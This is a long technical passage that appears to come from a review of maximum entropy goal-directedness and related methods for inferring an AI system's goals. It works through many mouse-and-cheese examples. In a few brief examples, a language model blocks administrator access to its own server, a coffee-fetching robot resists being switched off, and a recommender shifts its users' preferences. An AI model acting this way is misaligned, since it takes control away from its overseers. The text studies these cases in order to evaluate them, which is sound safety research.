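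Skalse and Abate's later results place stronger limits on what a learner can infer from behaviour. They measure the distance between two utility functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every policy in the same order. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, she can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true utility functions is below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large.

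A tiny error in the discount factor can greatly distort the inferred reward because the learner is free to choose V. Suppose she assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the true value is 0.98. She can add 0.99 · V(s′) − V(s) to the reward of every move without changing her predictions. For the real system, only 0.98 · V(s′) − V(s) would have no effect, so the remaining 0.01 · V(s′) is a real bonus for reaching state s′. If V is 1,000 in some corner of the grid, the bonus is 10, and the learner may report that a mouse whose cheese is worth 1 cares mostly about that corner.

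Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. At β = 1, a mouse that values cheese at +0.001 and its absence at −0.001 finds the cheese on 50.05% of trials, while a mouse with the opposite values finds it on 49.95%. It would take millions of trials to tell the two apart.

These are worst cases. A learner that considers only modest, simple utility functions would exclude one with a 1,000 in the corner, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the class may avoid some of these problems, provided that it still contains the true function. Some evidence also suggests that the typical case is milder. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred utilities, but better models reduced them.

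The score is much more stable than the inferred goal. The two nearly random mice both score less than a millionth of a nat, so an observer who confuses them infers a completely different goal but gets almost the same score. Computing known-utility MEG is also easier than inferring a goal, because the observer starts with a utility function and predicts behaviour from it. For a given utility function, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 alters the prediction only slightly. The instability arises when the observer infers utilities from behaviour.

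### Watching the system in more than one environment

The observer can learn more about the goal by changing the environment. In the example of the mouse at the junction, let x be the value of turning left and y the value of the nest. With the nest on the left, the logarithm of the odds of turning left is x + y, and the observed 80% means that x + y = 1.39. If she moves the nest to the right-hand tunnel, the logarithm becomes x − y. If the mouse still goes left 80% of the time, then x = 1.39 and y = 0, so it values only turning left. If it now goes left only 20% of the time, then x = 0 and y = 1.39, so it values only the nest. If it goes left half the time, it values both equally, at 0.69 each.

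Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two soft-optimal agents share a reward function but face sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine that function up to an added constant. Different discount factors can also be enough. A mouse that wants only the nest reaches it one step after turning left, so it turns left 78% of the time with a discount factor of 0.9 and 67% of the time with a discount factor of 0.5. A mouse that likes the turn itself goes left 80% of the time in both cases.

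The requirement that the environments be sufficiently different matters in practice. Suppose that in the second environment the left tunnel leads to the nest 99% of the time, instead of always, and the right tunnel leads there 1% of the time. The logarithm of the odds is then x + 0.98y, so the observer has to estimate y from a difference of 0.02y between the two environments. If her estimate of the 80% is off by half a percentage point, her estimate of y will be off by about 1.5, which is more than y itself.

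A deadline can replace a second environment. If the mouse sometimes reaches the junction with time for only one more move, it can't enjoy the nest, so its choice depends only on the turn itself. Cao and colleagues give the conditions under which this is enough: the rewards must not change over time, the mouse must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and its possible routes must vary enough in how much time it spends in each state.

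An experimenter who can design the agent's environments needs only a few of them to estimate its utility function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an agent that always acts optimally and cares only about which state it is in. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs off the states, lets the agent choose one from each pair, and repeats with the winners until one is left. She finds the worst state in a similar way. She then lets the agent choose between staying in some other state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. One environment can test all the remaining states at once. With 100 states, it takes about seven rounds to find the best, seven to find the worst, and seven more to estimate every other state's utility to within 1% of the range between them.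 Only the units and the zero point of the utilities remain unknown.

Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also tested a case where the experimenter could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 100 random mazes one at a time, and even the best left an average error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square. One of their illustrations shows why a single maze is not enough. An agent takes the shortest path to square x, which passes through square y. The agent may like only x, or it may like y a little too. Moving the walls so that y is near and x is far reveals that the agent sometimes prefers y.

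Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't rule out the reversed split. A mouse that hates cheese and always picks the worst option behaves exactly like a mouse that loves cheese and picks the best one, in every possible maze. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this sets their problem apart from the others, and the observer can resolve it only by assuming something about the planner.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists the assumptions needed to identify an agent's goal as Amin and Singh do. The agent must see everything relevant, maximise utility optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be able to build those environments. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. Such an agent might not even have the same goal in two different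 environments.

Extra environments can at least expose a false assumption. In a single environment, some utility function always makes the soft-optimal model fit the behaviour, but across several environments there may be none that does. Suppose the junction mouse goes left 80% of the time when the nest is on the left and 20% when it is on the right. Then x is zero, and the mouse should go left half the time when there is no nest. If it goes left 70% of the time, no fixed values for the turn and the nest fit all three results. Either its goal has changed between trials, or its mistakes are not the kind that the Boltzmann model assumes.

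## Which utility functions are allowed to compete

Unknown-utility MEG is for cases where the observer suspects that a system has a goal but can't say what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences, though nobody knows in what direction. The observer draws up a class of utility functions, computes the known-utility score for each one and keeps the highest:

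score(π) = max MEG_U(π), over every U in the class

Each utility function in the class has its own best-fitting β. The score depends on the class as well as the system, so observers who choose different classes can score the same behaviour differently.

### Target variables

An observer can specify a class by naming *target variables*, the features of the world that the system might care about, and allowing every utility function over their values. For the recommender, the target variable could be the users' preferences. The class then contains a function for each way of valuing those preferences, so the observer doesn't have to guess which one is right.

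The targets must include something that the system's decisions affect, or the score will be zero. They can also include things the system can't affect, and sometimes they need to. Suppose someone tells a robot to go left or right, with equal probability, and the robot always obeys. If the only target is the robot's final position, the robot scores zero, because it ends up on each side half the time, just as it would if it moved at random. If the targets are both the instruction and the final position, a utility function can reward a match between them, and the robot scores 0.69 nats.

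With the larger class, a top score shows only that the robot follows some fixed rule. A robot that always does the opposite of its instruction also scores 0.69 nats, and so does one that ignores the instruction and always goes left, because the class contains a utility function for each of these habits. The observer could instead use a single target, whether the robot did as it was told. Robots that always obey or always disobey would still score 0.69 nats, but the robot that always goes left would score zero.

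### Searching with a neural network

A class can contain infinitely many utility functions, so the observer needs a way to search it. MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function as a neural network with adjustable parameters θ and fit θ along with β. Each round of the search follows the procedure for known-utility MEG and also updates θ. For this update, the observer computes how much a small change in each parameter would raise the expected utility of the observed policy, subtracts how much it would raise that of the soft-optimal policy, and moves θ in the direction of the difference. She repeats these rounds until some stopping condition holds.

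The update to θ is easiest to follow when each outcome has its own adjustable utility. Each utility then changes in proportion to how often the real system reaches that outcome minus how often the modelled one does, so it rises if the model reaches the outcome too rarely. For example, one mouse always chooses half a piece of cheese over a whole piece or nothing. If all three utilities start at zero and β is 1, the modelled mouse chooses each outcome a third of the time. With a learning rate of 1, the utility of the half piece rises by 0.67 and the other two fall by 0.33. The modelled mouse now takes the half piece 58% of the time. Further updates bring the score towards log 3 = 1.10 nats, although the same mouse scored zero when the utility function was for as much cheese as possible.

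(Two slips in the published algorithm matter to anyone who wants to code it. The line that updates θ starts from the old β instead of the old θ. The update also lacks a factor of β, and without that factor the search moves the wrong way whenever β is negative.)

When each outcome has its own utility, the accuracy has a single peak, and the search can find it. A neural network's parameters affect the utilities in a more complicated way, so the search may stop at a function that no small adjustment improves, even though a very different one would score higher. The algorithm still returns the score of a function in the class, so the maximum is at least that high. This is why MacDermott and colleagues describe the output as a lower bound.

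The bound is only approximate if the observer estimates the expected utilities by sampling, as she must in a large environment. If her recordings are short, the result can be too high, just as fitting β to ten trials made a mouse that acted at random look slightly interested in cheese. A network can fit chance patterns more closely than β alone can, because it has many more parameters.

### Wide and narrow classes

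Adding a utility function to the class can't lower the score, because the observer keeps the highest score. A narrow class may not include the real goal. Suppose that cheese and water each appear on the left or the right, independently of each other, and a thirsty mouse always goes to the water. It finds the cheese half the time, so it scores zero for every utility function over cheese. If the observer also considers utility functions over water, the score rises to 0.69 nats.

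A low score means that the analyst found no goal among those she considered. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and they warn that the score may be misleadingly low if the set leaves out the variable that matters. The score will also be low if the network used in the search settles on a poor utility function.

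A high score from a wide class can be just as uninformative, as the robots show. One check is to work out what an arbitrary system would score. A robot can follow one of four fixed rules: obey, disobey, go left or go right. If the target is obedience, two of the four rules get the top score, so an arbitrary rule averages 0.35 nats. If instruction and position are separate targets, all four get the top score and the average is 0.69 nats, so an observer who sees that score learns nothing about the robot's goal.

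### When a narrower goal fits better

The second CliffWorld experiment shows what a search over utility functions tends to find. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, computed an optimal policy for each version, and scored it both for the environment's own reward and with a neural network searching over utilities of the agent's position. The unknown-utility scores are averages over several runs:

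| Goal squares | Known-utility MEG (nats) | Unknown-utility MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

In the first row, the search fell short of the true maximum. The environment's reward depends only on position, so if the network can represent that reward, the maximum is at least 37.8, but the runs averaged 34.3. Each run gives a lower bound on the maximum, so the highest run would be a better estimate than the average. An observer who has a known-utility score for some function in the class can also use that score as a floor.

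Known-utility MEG falls as the goal grows from one square to three, then rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at four squares. The paper's text reports only that the score decreased as the task became easier. The rise can't be due to chance, because the known-utility calculation involves no randomness.

For an optimal policy, the known-utility score equals the maximum entropy of any policy minus the maximum entropy of any optimal policy. It measures how little freedom the goal leaves to a system that pursues it perfectly. Enlarging a goal usually adds freedom but can remove it. Suppose three of a mouse's four moves lead to cheese in two steps, and the mouse gets less utility from cheese that takes longer to reach. Its choice scores log(4/3) = 0.29 nats. If someone puts another piece of cheese one step away in the fourth direction, only that move is optimal and the score rises to log 4 = 1.39 nats, although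 cheese is now easier to get. Something similar may have happened in CliffWorld, but MacDermott and colleagues don't give enough detail to tell.

Unknown-utility MEG stays between 32 and 36 throughout. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the optimal policy goes to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the real reward does. Their maps of where the agent spends its time show that it heads for the same part of the goal even with four goal squares.

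The same thing happens with ten doors, five of which have cheese behind them. A mouse that always opens the third door, which is one of the five, scores log 2 = 0.69 nats for wanting cheese and log 10 = 2.30 for wanting to be behind the third door. The extra 1.61 nats come from the mouse always choosing the same cheese door, which the desire for cheese doesn't explain. A mouse that spread its choices evenly over the five doors would also score 0.69 for wanting cheese, but only 0.04 for wanting to be behind the third door, and no narrower goal would score above 0.69.

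In CliffWorld we know that the narrower goal is wrong, because the experimenters computed the policy from the broader one. The utility function with the highest score is therefore a poor guide to what a system was built or trained to do. To find out whether the mouse is after cheese or the third door, an observer can move the cheese away from the third door and see where the mouse goes.

### Means that look like ends

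A system that pursues one thing usually has to control other things on the way, and these means can look like goals in their own right. Let T be the final target and S the variables through which the system's decisions affect it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if S *screens off* the decisions from T, meaning that the decisions give no further information about T once S is known, then the score for S is at least as high as the score for T.

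Suppose a mouse can enter one of three chambers. The left and middle chambers dispense food 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. Let the utility of food be 1 and of no food 0. The observer can also define a matching utility function over chambers, where each chamber's utility is the average utility of entering it. This gives the left, middle and right chambers utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, because the chamber alone determines the chance of food. The same policies therefore have the highest entropy at each level of expected utility, and the mouse gets the same score under both functions.

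That construction works for any utility function over T, so the observer can get any score with S that she can get with T. The class for S may also contain functions that score higher. If the mouse always goes left, it scores log(3/2) = 0.41 nats for food but log 3 = 1.10 nats for being in the left chamber, so it looks more attached to the chamber than to the food.

The theorem doesn't apply when the best means depend on circumstances. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats for getting cheese and zero for its final position, since it wants to be on the left in some trials and on the right in others. Position doesn't screen off the move from the result, because the cheese's location affects both.

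MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow, so an evaluator testing for long-term goals doesn't have to wait a week for evidence. But "tomorrow" has to include everything through which today's decisions could affect next week. If the agent's plan depends on a message that nobody records, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent is goal-directed towards the part of tomorrow that the evaluator does record.

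MEG therefore also can't distinguish final goals from instrumental ones, which a system pursues only for what they lead to. A system might score high for acquiring money because it values money itself or because it wants to buy something. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment that can tell these apart by cutting the link between the variable the system pursues and everything downstream of it, then checking whether the system still adapts its behaviour to changes in how that variable works. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time. If it slipped 75% of the time, a mouse that wanted cheese would learn to set off in the opposite direction. But if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would have no reason to adapt to the ice, which would show that it valued its position only as a means.

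The experiment requires the mouse to know about each change and respond optimally. A trained AI system with frozen parameters usually won't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as part of the agent. An experimenter would have to retrain the system after each change.

Side effects raise a similar problem. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob's only alternative was to do nothing, he scores 0.69 nats both for getting the money and for destroying the car. Ward and colleagues say that an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were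 going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. This definition deliberately counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to obtain the beans and, if necessary, to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. The definition therefore distinguishes goals from side effects, but distinguishing means from ends still requires the experiment of Kenton and colleagues.

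### Keeping the class from fitting everything

One way to stop a class of utility functions from fitting every predictable behaviour is to leave the system's own actions out of the targets. MacDermott and colleagues also mention penalising complex utility functions. A third way is to test the fitted function on behaviour that the observer didn't use to fit it.

Imagine 100 rooms, each with ten numbered doors and cheese behind one of them at random. One mouse always opens the door with the cheese. A second has a favourite door in each room, unrelated to the cheese, and a third opens door 3 everywhere. The second and third mice find the cheese in ten rooms, as chance would predict. The table gives their scores in nats:

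| | Any utility over rooms and doors | Cheese only | Any utility, minus a penalty | Tested on 20 new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cheese | 230 | 230 | almost 230 | 46 |
| Favourite door in each room | 230 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always door 3 | 230 | 0 | 228 | 46 |

The penalty here is the information needed to write the utility function down. Naming one door out of ten takes log 10 = 2.30 nats. A list of 100 favourite doors takes 230 nats, which cancels the 230 nats it adds to the second mouse's score and leaves that score at zero. The third mouse keeps nearly all of its score because the observer has to name door 3 only once. As with program length, the size of the penalty depends on the language the observer uses.

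In the last column, the observer fits utility functions to 80 rooms and tests them on the other 20. For the first mouse, "wants cheese" and a list of the 80 doors it opened fit those 80 rooms equally well, but the list gives no prediction for the other 20. The test rooms have to be new because, if the mice went back to the same 80 rooms, the second mouse would open the same doors again and its list would pass the test. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that changing a system's circumstances might separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to fit under particular conditions, but they leave this to future work.

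Only the restriction to cheese catches the third mouse, which may just have a habit. The penalty and the new rooms don't. The restriction works because the observer knew what to leave out, and it fails when the state of the world includes a record of what the system did. Suppose the mouse leaves footprints in sand on the floor. A utility function that rewards leftward footprints doesn't mention actions, but it gives a mouse that goes left 80% of the time the same 0.193 nats as a utility function that rewards going left.

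Many AI agents leave footprints of this kind. An agent that works on a computer may write each command to a log file, so if the observer treats the contents of the disk as a target, she again lets utility depend on the agent's actions. Random disturbances don't prevent this. If the mouse on ice slips a quarter of the time, its choice changes its chance of ending up on the left from 25% to 75%, which is half the effect it would have on dry ground. Doubling the utility of being on the left compensates for this. The observer can guard against the problem by choosing targets that many different sequences of actions would bring about, such as a program passing its tests.

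### Constant utilities

A utility function that gives every outcome the same value poses the opposite problem, because every policy is optimal for it. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define an agent as anything that responds rationally to some utility function, which makes every variable in a causal model an agent with a constant utility function. They note that describing a variable this way makes no false predictions, but only because all the predictions are vacuous.

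They add the condition that a *non-trivial* agent must change its policy in some circumstances. This excludes a rock but not constant utilities, since any system that changes its policy for any reason still responds rationally to a constant utility. MEG needs no extra condition, because a constant utility function always scores zero. But MEG doesn't require a system to adapt, so a mouse that always turns left can still get the top score for going left.

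MEG is discontinuous at constant utility functions. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores zero if cheese and no cheese have equal utility, but 0.69 nats if cheese has a millionth more, because β can grow a million times larger to compensate. An observer who thinks so slight a preference shouldn't count has to cap β, which makes the score depend on the units of utility again.

### How finely to describe a goal

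Rajcic and Søgaard object that a goal has no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. We can make a goal more specific by adding conditions, and it is hard to say which version the system is pursuing. Rajcic and Søgaard think that definitions precise enough to settle this would be impractical and might not apply beyond toy examples.

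A defender can reply that MEG gives each description its own score, and that the scores differ whenever the descriptions predict different behaviour. Suppose five of ten boxes contain cheese, and one of those five is brie:

| | Score for cheese | Score for brie |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the brie | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Takes any of the five cheeses equally often | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The first mouse is better described as wanting brie and the second as wanting cheese. If the brie were the only cheese on offer, both descriptions would score 2.30 nats, and the observer would have to add other cheeses to learn more.

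This answers the objection for known-utility MEG, where the observer compares descriptions that she has written down. It is less convincing for unknown-utility MEG. A more detailed target variable can raise the score but not lower it, because any utility function over "cheese or no cheese" is also a utility function over kinds of cheese. The maximum therefore tends towards the most detailed description available, as it did towards the nearest squares in CliffWorld. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score may change if the observer replaces a yes-or-no target with a finer one. Two evaluators can compare their results only if they use the same targets.

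Evaluators see only some of the situations a system could face, and they worry about the others. Rajcic and Søgaard use the example of a language model that blocks administrator access to the server it runs on. From one such incident, an evaluator can't tell whether the model was acting against that one administrator, all administrators or any outside interference. The three descriptions get the same score until a second administrator logs in or someone tries to shut the server down by other means. A follower of Dennett might reasonably say that if two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, there is no further fact about which one is the real goal, but these three descriptions predict different behaviour in situations the evaluator hasn't seen.

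## What the observer assumes about the environment

To predict what a cheese-loving mouse would do, the observer needs a model of its environment as well as a utility function. If she is wrong about which moves the mouse can make, what they lead to or what it can sense, the score may be too high or too low, or it may be the right size but mean the opposite of what she thinks.

### The list of actions

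Suppose the observer counts four moves instead of two, and three of them lead to the cheese. The mouse still gets there on 80% of trials and spreads its choices evenly over the three good moves. The best prediction then has an accuracy of

0.8 · log(0.8/3) + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −1.379

A uniform guess has an accuracy of log(1/4) = −1.386, so the score falls from 0.193 to 0.007 nats. A mouse that moved at random would now find the cheese 75% of the time, which is only slightly less than 80%.

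In general, if a share f of the listed actions leads to the cheese and the mouse gets there with probability p, the score is

p · log(p/f) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

For the 80% mouse this gives:

| Actions that lead to the cheese | Score (nats) | Sign of β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.666 | positive |
| 1 of 2 | 0.193 | positive |
| 3 of 4 | 0.007 | positive |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | – |
| 9 of 10 | 0.044 | negative |

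In the last row the mouse does worse than chance, so it seems to avoid cheese.

These differences are reasonable if the mouse really has that many moves. But, as in the red bus and blue bus problem, the number of moves can also depend on how the observer describes them. If she records walking, trotting and running towards the cheese as three actions, and moving away as one, she gets 0.007 for a mouse that would otherwise score 0.193.

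Listing moves that the mouse can't make has the opposite effect. Suppose the mouse is in a corridor where it can only go left or right, but the observer thinks it could also dig or climb out, neither of which leads to cheese. A mouse that turns left or right at random then scores 0.14 nats for wanting cheese, because it finds the cheese half the time and she expected a random mouse to find it a quarter of the time. The 80% mouse scores 0.67, even though her prediction of it gets worse, with its accuracy falling from −0.50 to −0.72. The score rises only because the uniform guess gets worse by more. An observer choosing between two such lists should therefore compare their accuracies on the same recorded moves rather than their scores.

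### What the system knows

A mouse that moves away from the cheese on 80% of trials may dislike cheese, or it may love cheese but misread the smell, going right when the scent is stronger on the left. The best-fitting β is −0.69 if the observer calculates expected utility from where the cheese really is, and +0.69 if she uses where the mouse thinks it is. The unsigned score is 0.193 nats in both cases, but the signed variant changes from −0.193 to +0.193. More trials of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, but she could put the cheese in plain view and see whether the mouse eats it.

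Poor senses can also hide a goal. Imagine a mouse that always follows its nose, which points to the correct side only 60% of the time. An observer who records only the cheese's position gives the mouse a score of 0.02 nats. If she also knows what the nose indicated on each trial, the score is the maximum, 0.69 nats, because following its nose is the best this mouse can do.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead accounts for inability by comparing an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. On its scale, 0 is random performance and 1 is full use, so the mouse with the poor nose would score 1. A score above 1 shows that the evaluator has misjudged the agent's capabilities. With MEG, a wrong assumption about the mouse's senses still produces a score within the normal range, so the score doesn't reveal the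 mistake.

The observer can often log the exact input an AI system received, but she still has to guess what the system concluded from it.

### Where the system ends

In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse on ice slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. Suppose it always sets off towards the cheese. If the observer records the direction in which it sets off, the mouse scores 0.69 nats. If she treats the slipping as part of the mouse and records only where it ends up, she sees it reach the cheese 75% of the time, and it scores 0.13 nats. Both scores are correct, but they describe different systems, and only the second system includes the slipping.

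Abel and colleagues argue that agency always depends on choices like this. They adopt a definition with four conditions, and argue that an observer can't check any of them without first making a choice of her own:

- An agent has a boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For a learning program, the boundary might enclose a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers.
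- An agent is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't knock itself over. But whether a causal model shows a decision at some point depends on which variables the modeller included.
- An agent has a goal. Since some goal fits any behaviour, the observer needs a rule for which goals count.
- An agent adapts. A policy that responds differently to different inputs seems to adapt, but one can also call it a fixed rule that never changes.

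Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a *reference frame*. They anticipate the objection that moving the boundary only picks out a different system, as with the slippery paws, and reply that their argument doesn't depend on the boundary alone.

They are right that the verdict depends on the frame, and the scores in this section show how much. Their stronger claim, that the choice of frame is arbitrary, is less convincing. They don't define frames formally or prove the claim, and they suggest that frames could be selected for their predictive or explanatory power. Speed also depends on a reference frame, and we can still measure it. However, physicists have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and there is no general rule for converting a MEG score, so two evaluators who draw the boundary in different places may have no way to reconcile their results.

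Some scores are more sensitive to the boundary than others. Suppose a program goes towards the cheese whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.8. If the random number generator is outside the boundary, the number is one of the program's inputs, and the program is perfectly predictable. Its score for wanting cheese is still 0.193 nats, because that score depends only on the program's average utility. But if the observer also considers utility functions that depend on the random number, one of them rewards exactly what the program does, and the score rises to 0.69 nats.

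A badly placed boundary can hide a goal. In an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent. Since the critic's only aim is to predict accurately, an analyst using it would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, when in practice it is. They also draw a simpler diagram with one agent that maximises reward.

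Jørgensen and colleagues justify that simpler diagram using *causal abstraction*, a formal test of whether a coarse model faithfully represents the causal relationships in a detailed one. Grouping the actor and critic as one reward-seeking agent passes the test, even though neither maximises reward on its own. The observer may therefore have several acceptable boundaries to choose from, but each must pass this test.

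### Other agents

Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG's diagrams describe one agent in an otherwise random environment, while real agents interact with people and with each other. In their example, two mice look for the same cheese. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move simultaneously. Because each decision influences the other, the diagram contains a loop, and the observer can't calculate the probabilities by working from causes to effects.

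Part of this difficulty comes from the description. If the mice really move at the same moment, each can react only to earlier moves, so a graph with a separate variable for each moment has no loop.

Strategic behavior is harder to handle. Suppose the mice are competing, and mouse B sees mouse A walk away from the cheese. A may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing to lure B away. B's best response depends on A's policy, and A's best policy depends on how B will respond.

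*Multi-agent influence diagrams* can represent this. They give each mouse its own decisions and utilities, and the analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which neither mouse could do better by changing only its own. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and that the analyst has to assume what the mice know about each other and whether they are cooperating. Another approach models the problem from one mouse's point of view and lists possible models of the other. But B's model of A may include A's model of B, and so on, which soon becomes too much to compute. Neither approach supplies a MEG score. In a Nash equilibrium, both mice choose perfectly, and a noisy version would need a β for each mouse.

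An observer who wants to score only one of the mice can often avoid all this by treating the other mouse as part of the environment. Suppose both sides have equally good cheese, but a mouse can eat only if it is alone. B picks a side at random, and A sees B's choice and always goes to the other side. If the observer leaves B out, A seems to choose at random between equal pieces and scores zero. If she includes B's move as something A can see, A scores 0.69 nats for wanting to eat. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the measure assumes other agents' decisions have no effect on an agent's utility, but a causal influence diagram allows such effects if the other agent appears as a chance variable.

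The method can also handle a bluff if the observer knows how B responds. Walking away from the cheese is then just a first step that makes A more likely to eat later. The method stops working when B changes its responses because A has changed its policy. To score A, the observer has to calculate what would happen if A behaved differently, and she may not be able to predict that from her record of B's responses to the real A.

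### Situations the system has not met

MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores, because MEG describes only how a system behaves in the situations it actually reaches. For example, suppose a building has two wings, each with 100 forks and a piece of cheese on one side of every fork. Two mice are placed at the entrance. Both mice would always turn towards the cheese in the left wing and turn at random in the right wing. They differ only at the entrance, where one always goes left and the other always goes right. The first mouse scores 69.3 nats for wanting cheese, and the second scores zero.

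This matters for AI systems because developers test them in one set of situations and use them in another. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines an especially risky kind of change. In training, the same behaviour nearly always serves both the intended goal and some other goal, the *proxy*, but after deployment it rarely serves both.

Suppose the cheese is in a lit chamber on 99% of training trials and in a dark one on the rest. A mouse that always goes to the light scores 0.69 nats per trial for wanting light and 0.64 for wanting cheese, so an evaluator might easily think it wants cheese. After deployment, the cheese is in the dark chamber 99% of the time, and the mouse still goes to the light. Its score for cheese is still 0.64, because the score doesn't depend on the sign of β, which is now negative. If the evaluator kept the β from training, she would expect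 the mouse to find the cheese 99% of the time, and her predictions would be 3.87 nats per trial worse than a uniform guess.

### Defining agents by how they adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A mouse may learn to go right if the cheese is there 90% of the time. If someone then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that is after cheese will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it won't grow if someone widens the pipe.

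The algorithm tests for such responses by changing how one part of the system works, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the policy changes. It counts a response as a decision only if the response disappears when the action no longer affects anything, because there is then no reason to adapt.

By this test, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone connected it to a cooler instead of a heater. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. The same is true of a trained policy and its training process.

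The test can expose influence that a diagram leaves out. Some researchers proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it has no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to content would change the model and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to how it influences people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

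MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this definition, raise several objections to it. The most serious concerns *mechanism variables*, which describe how the other variables work. The slipperiness of the ice is a mechanism variable, while the mouse's position on a given trial is an ordinary variable. The modeller has to decide which variables are mechanisms, but the definition includes no criterion for this. MacDermott and colleagues show that the algorithm finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse and none in another, although both describe essentially the same causal model.

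In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their work, Ryan Carey, another researcher on causal models of agents, similarly asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a coauthor, replies that when a situation repeats, the division follows naturally from the ordinary variables, and that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. This answer is reasonable for a mouse that goes through the same maze every day, but it is less helpful to someone evaluating a finished AI model, who wants to know about the model rather than the process that made it.

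The other objections are that the definition gives a yes-or-no answer while Dennett's view suggests that agency comes in degrees, that it treats utilities as variables in the world instead of hypotheses about a mind, and that the algorithm is hard to apply in practice. Everitt largely grants the last point, saying the main value of the work is conceptual. The algorithm can also miscount agents. When a human and a robot share a utility function, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

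MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG's main drawback is that it may not generalise beyond the situations in which the observer measured it. They suggest computing it under deliberate changes to the environment, and the mouse on ice shows how this might help. Suppose that the mouse slips 25% of the time on half the trials and 75% of the time on the other half, when it should set off away from the cheese. It can see which kind of ice it is on. A mouse that always sets off towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats on the first kind of ice alone. Over both kinds, with a single β, it scores zero because its average utility is no better than chance. A mouse that adapts scores 0.69 over both. This gives a graded version of Kenton and colleagues' test, although the observer has to decide which changes to include and how often each should occur.

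### When past behaviour rules out an action

If the observer can't test the AI system in the new environment, she has to predict its behaviour there from its behaviour in the old one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much she can infer under generous assumptions. They assume that the AI system has an internal model of the world and always picks the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of each action are correct in the training environment, which they call *grounding*. The observer knows the utility function, has data on the results of every action in training, and can assume that the AI knows what has changed in the new environment.

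Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to give as many patients as possible a good outcome. Blood pressure, which can be 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. There are five equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind | Blood pressure | Outcome with A | Outcome with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad | good |
| 2 | 0 | bad | good |
| 3 | 0 | good | bad |
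| 4 | 1 | good | good |
| 5 | 0 | bad | bad |

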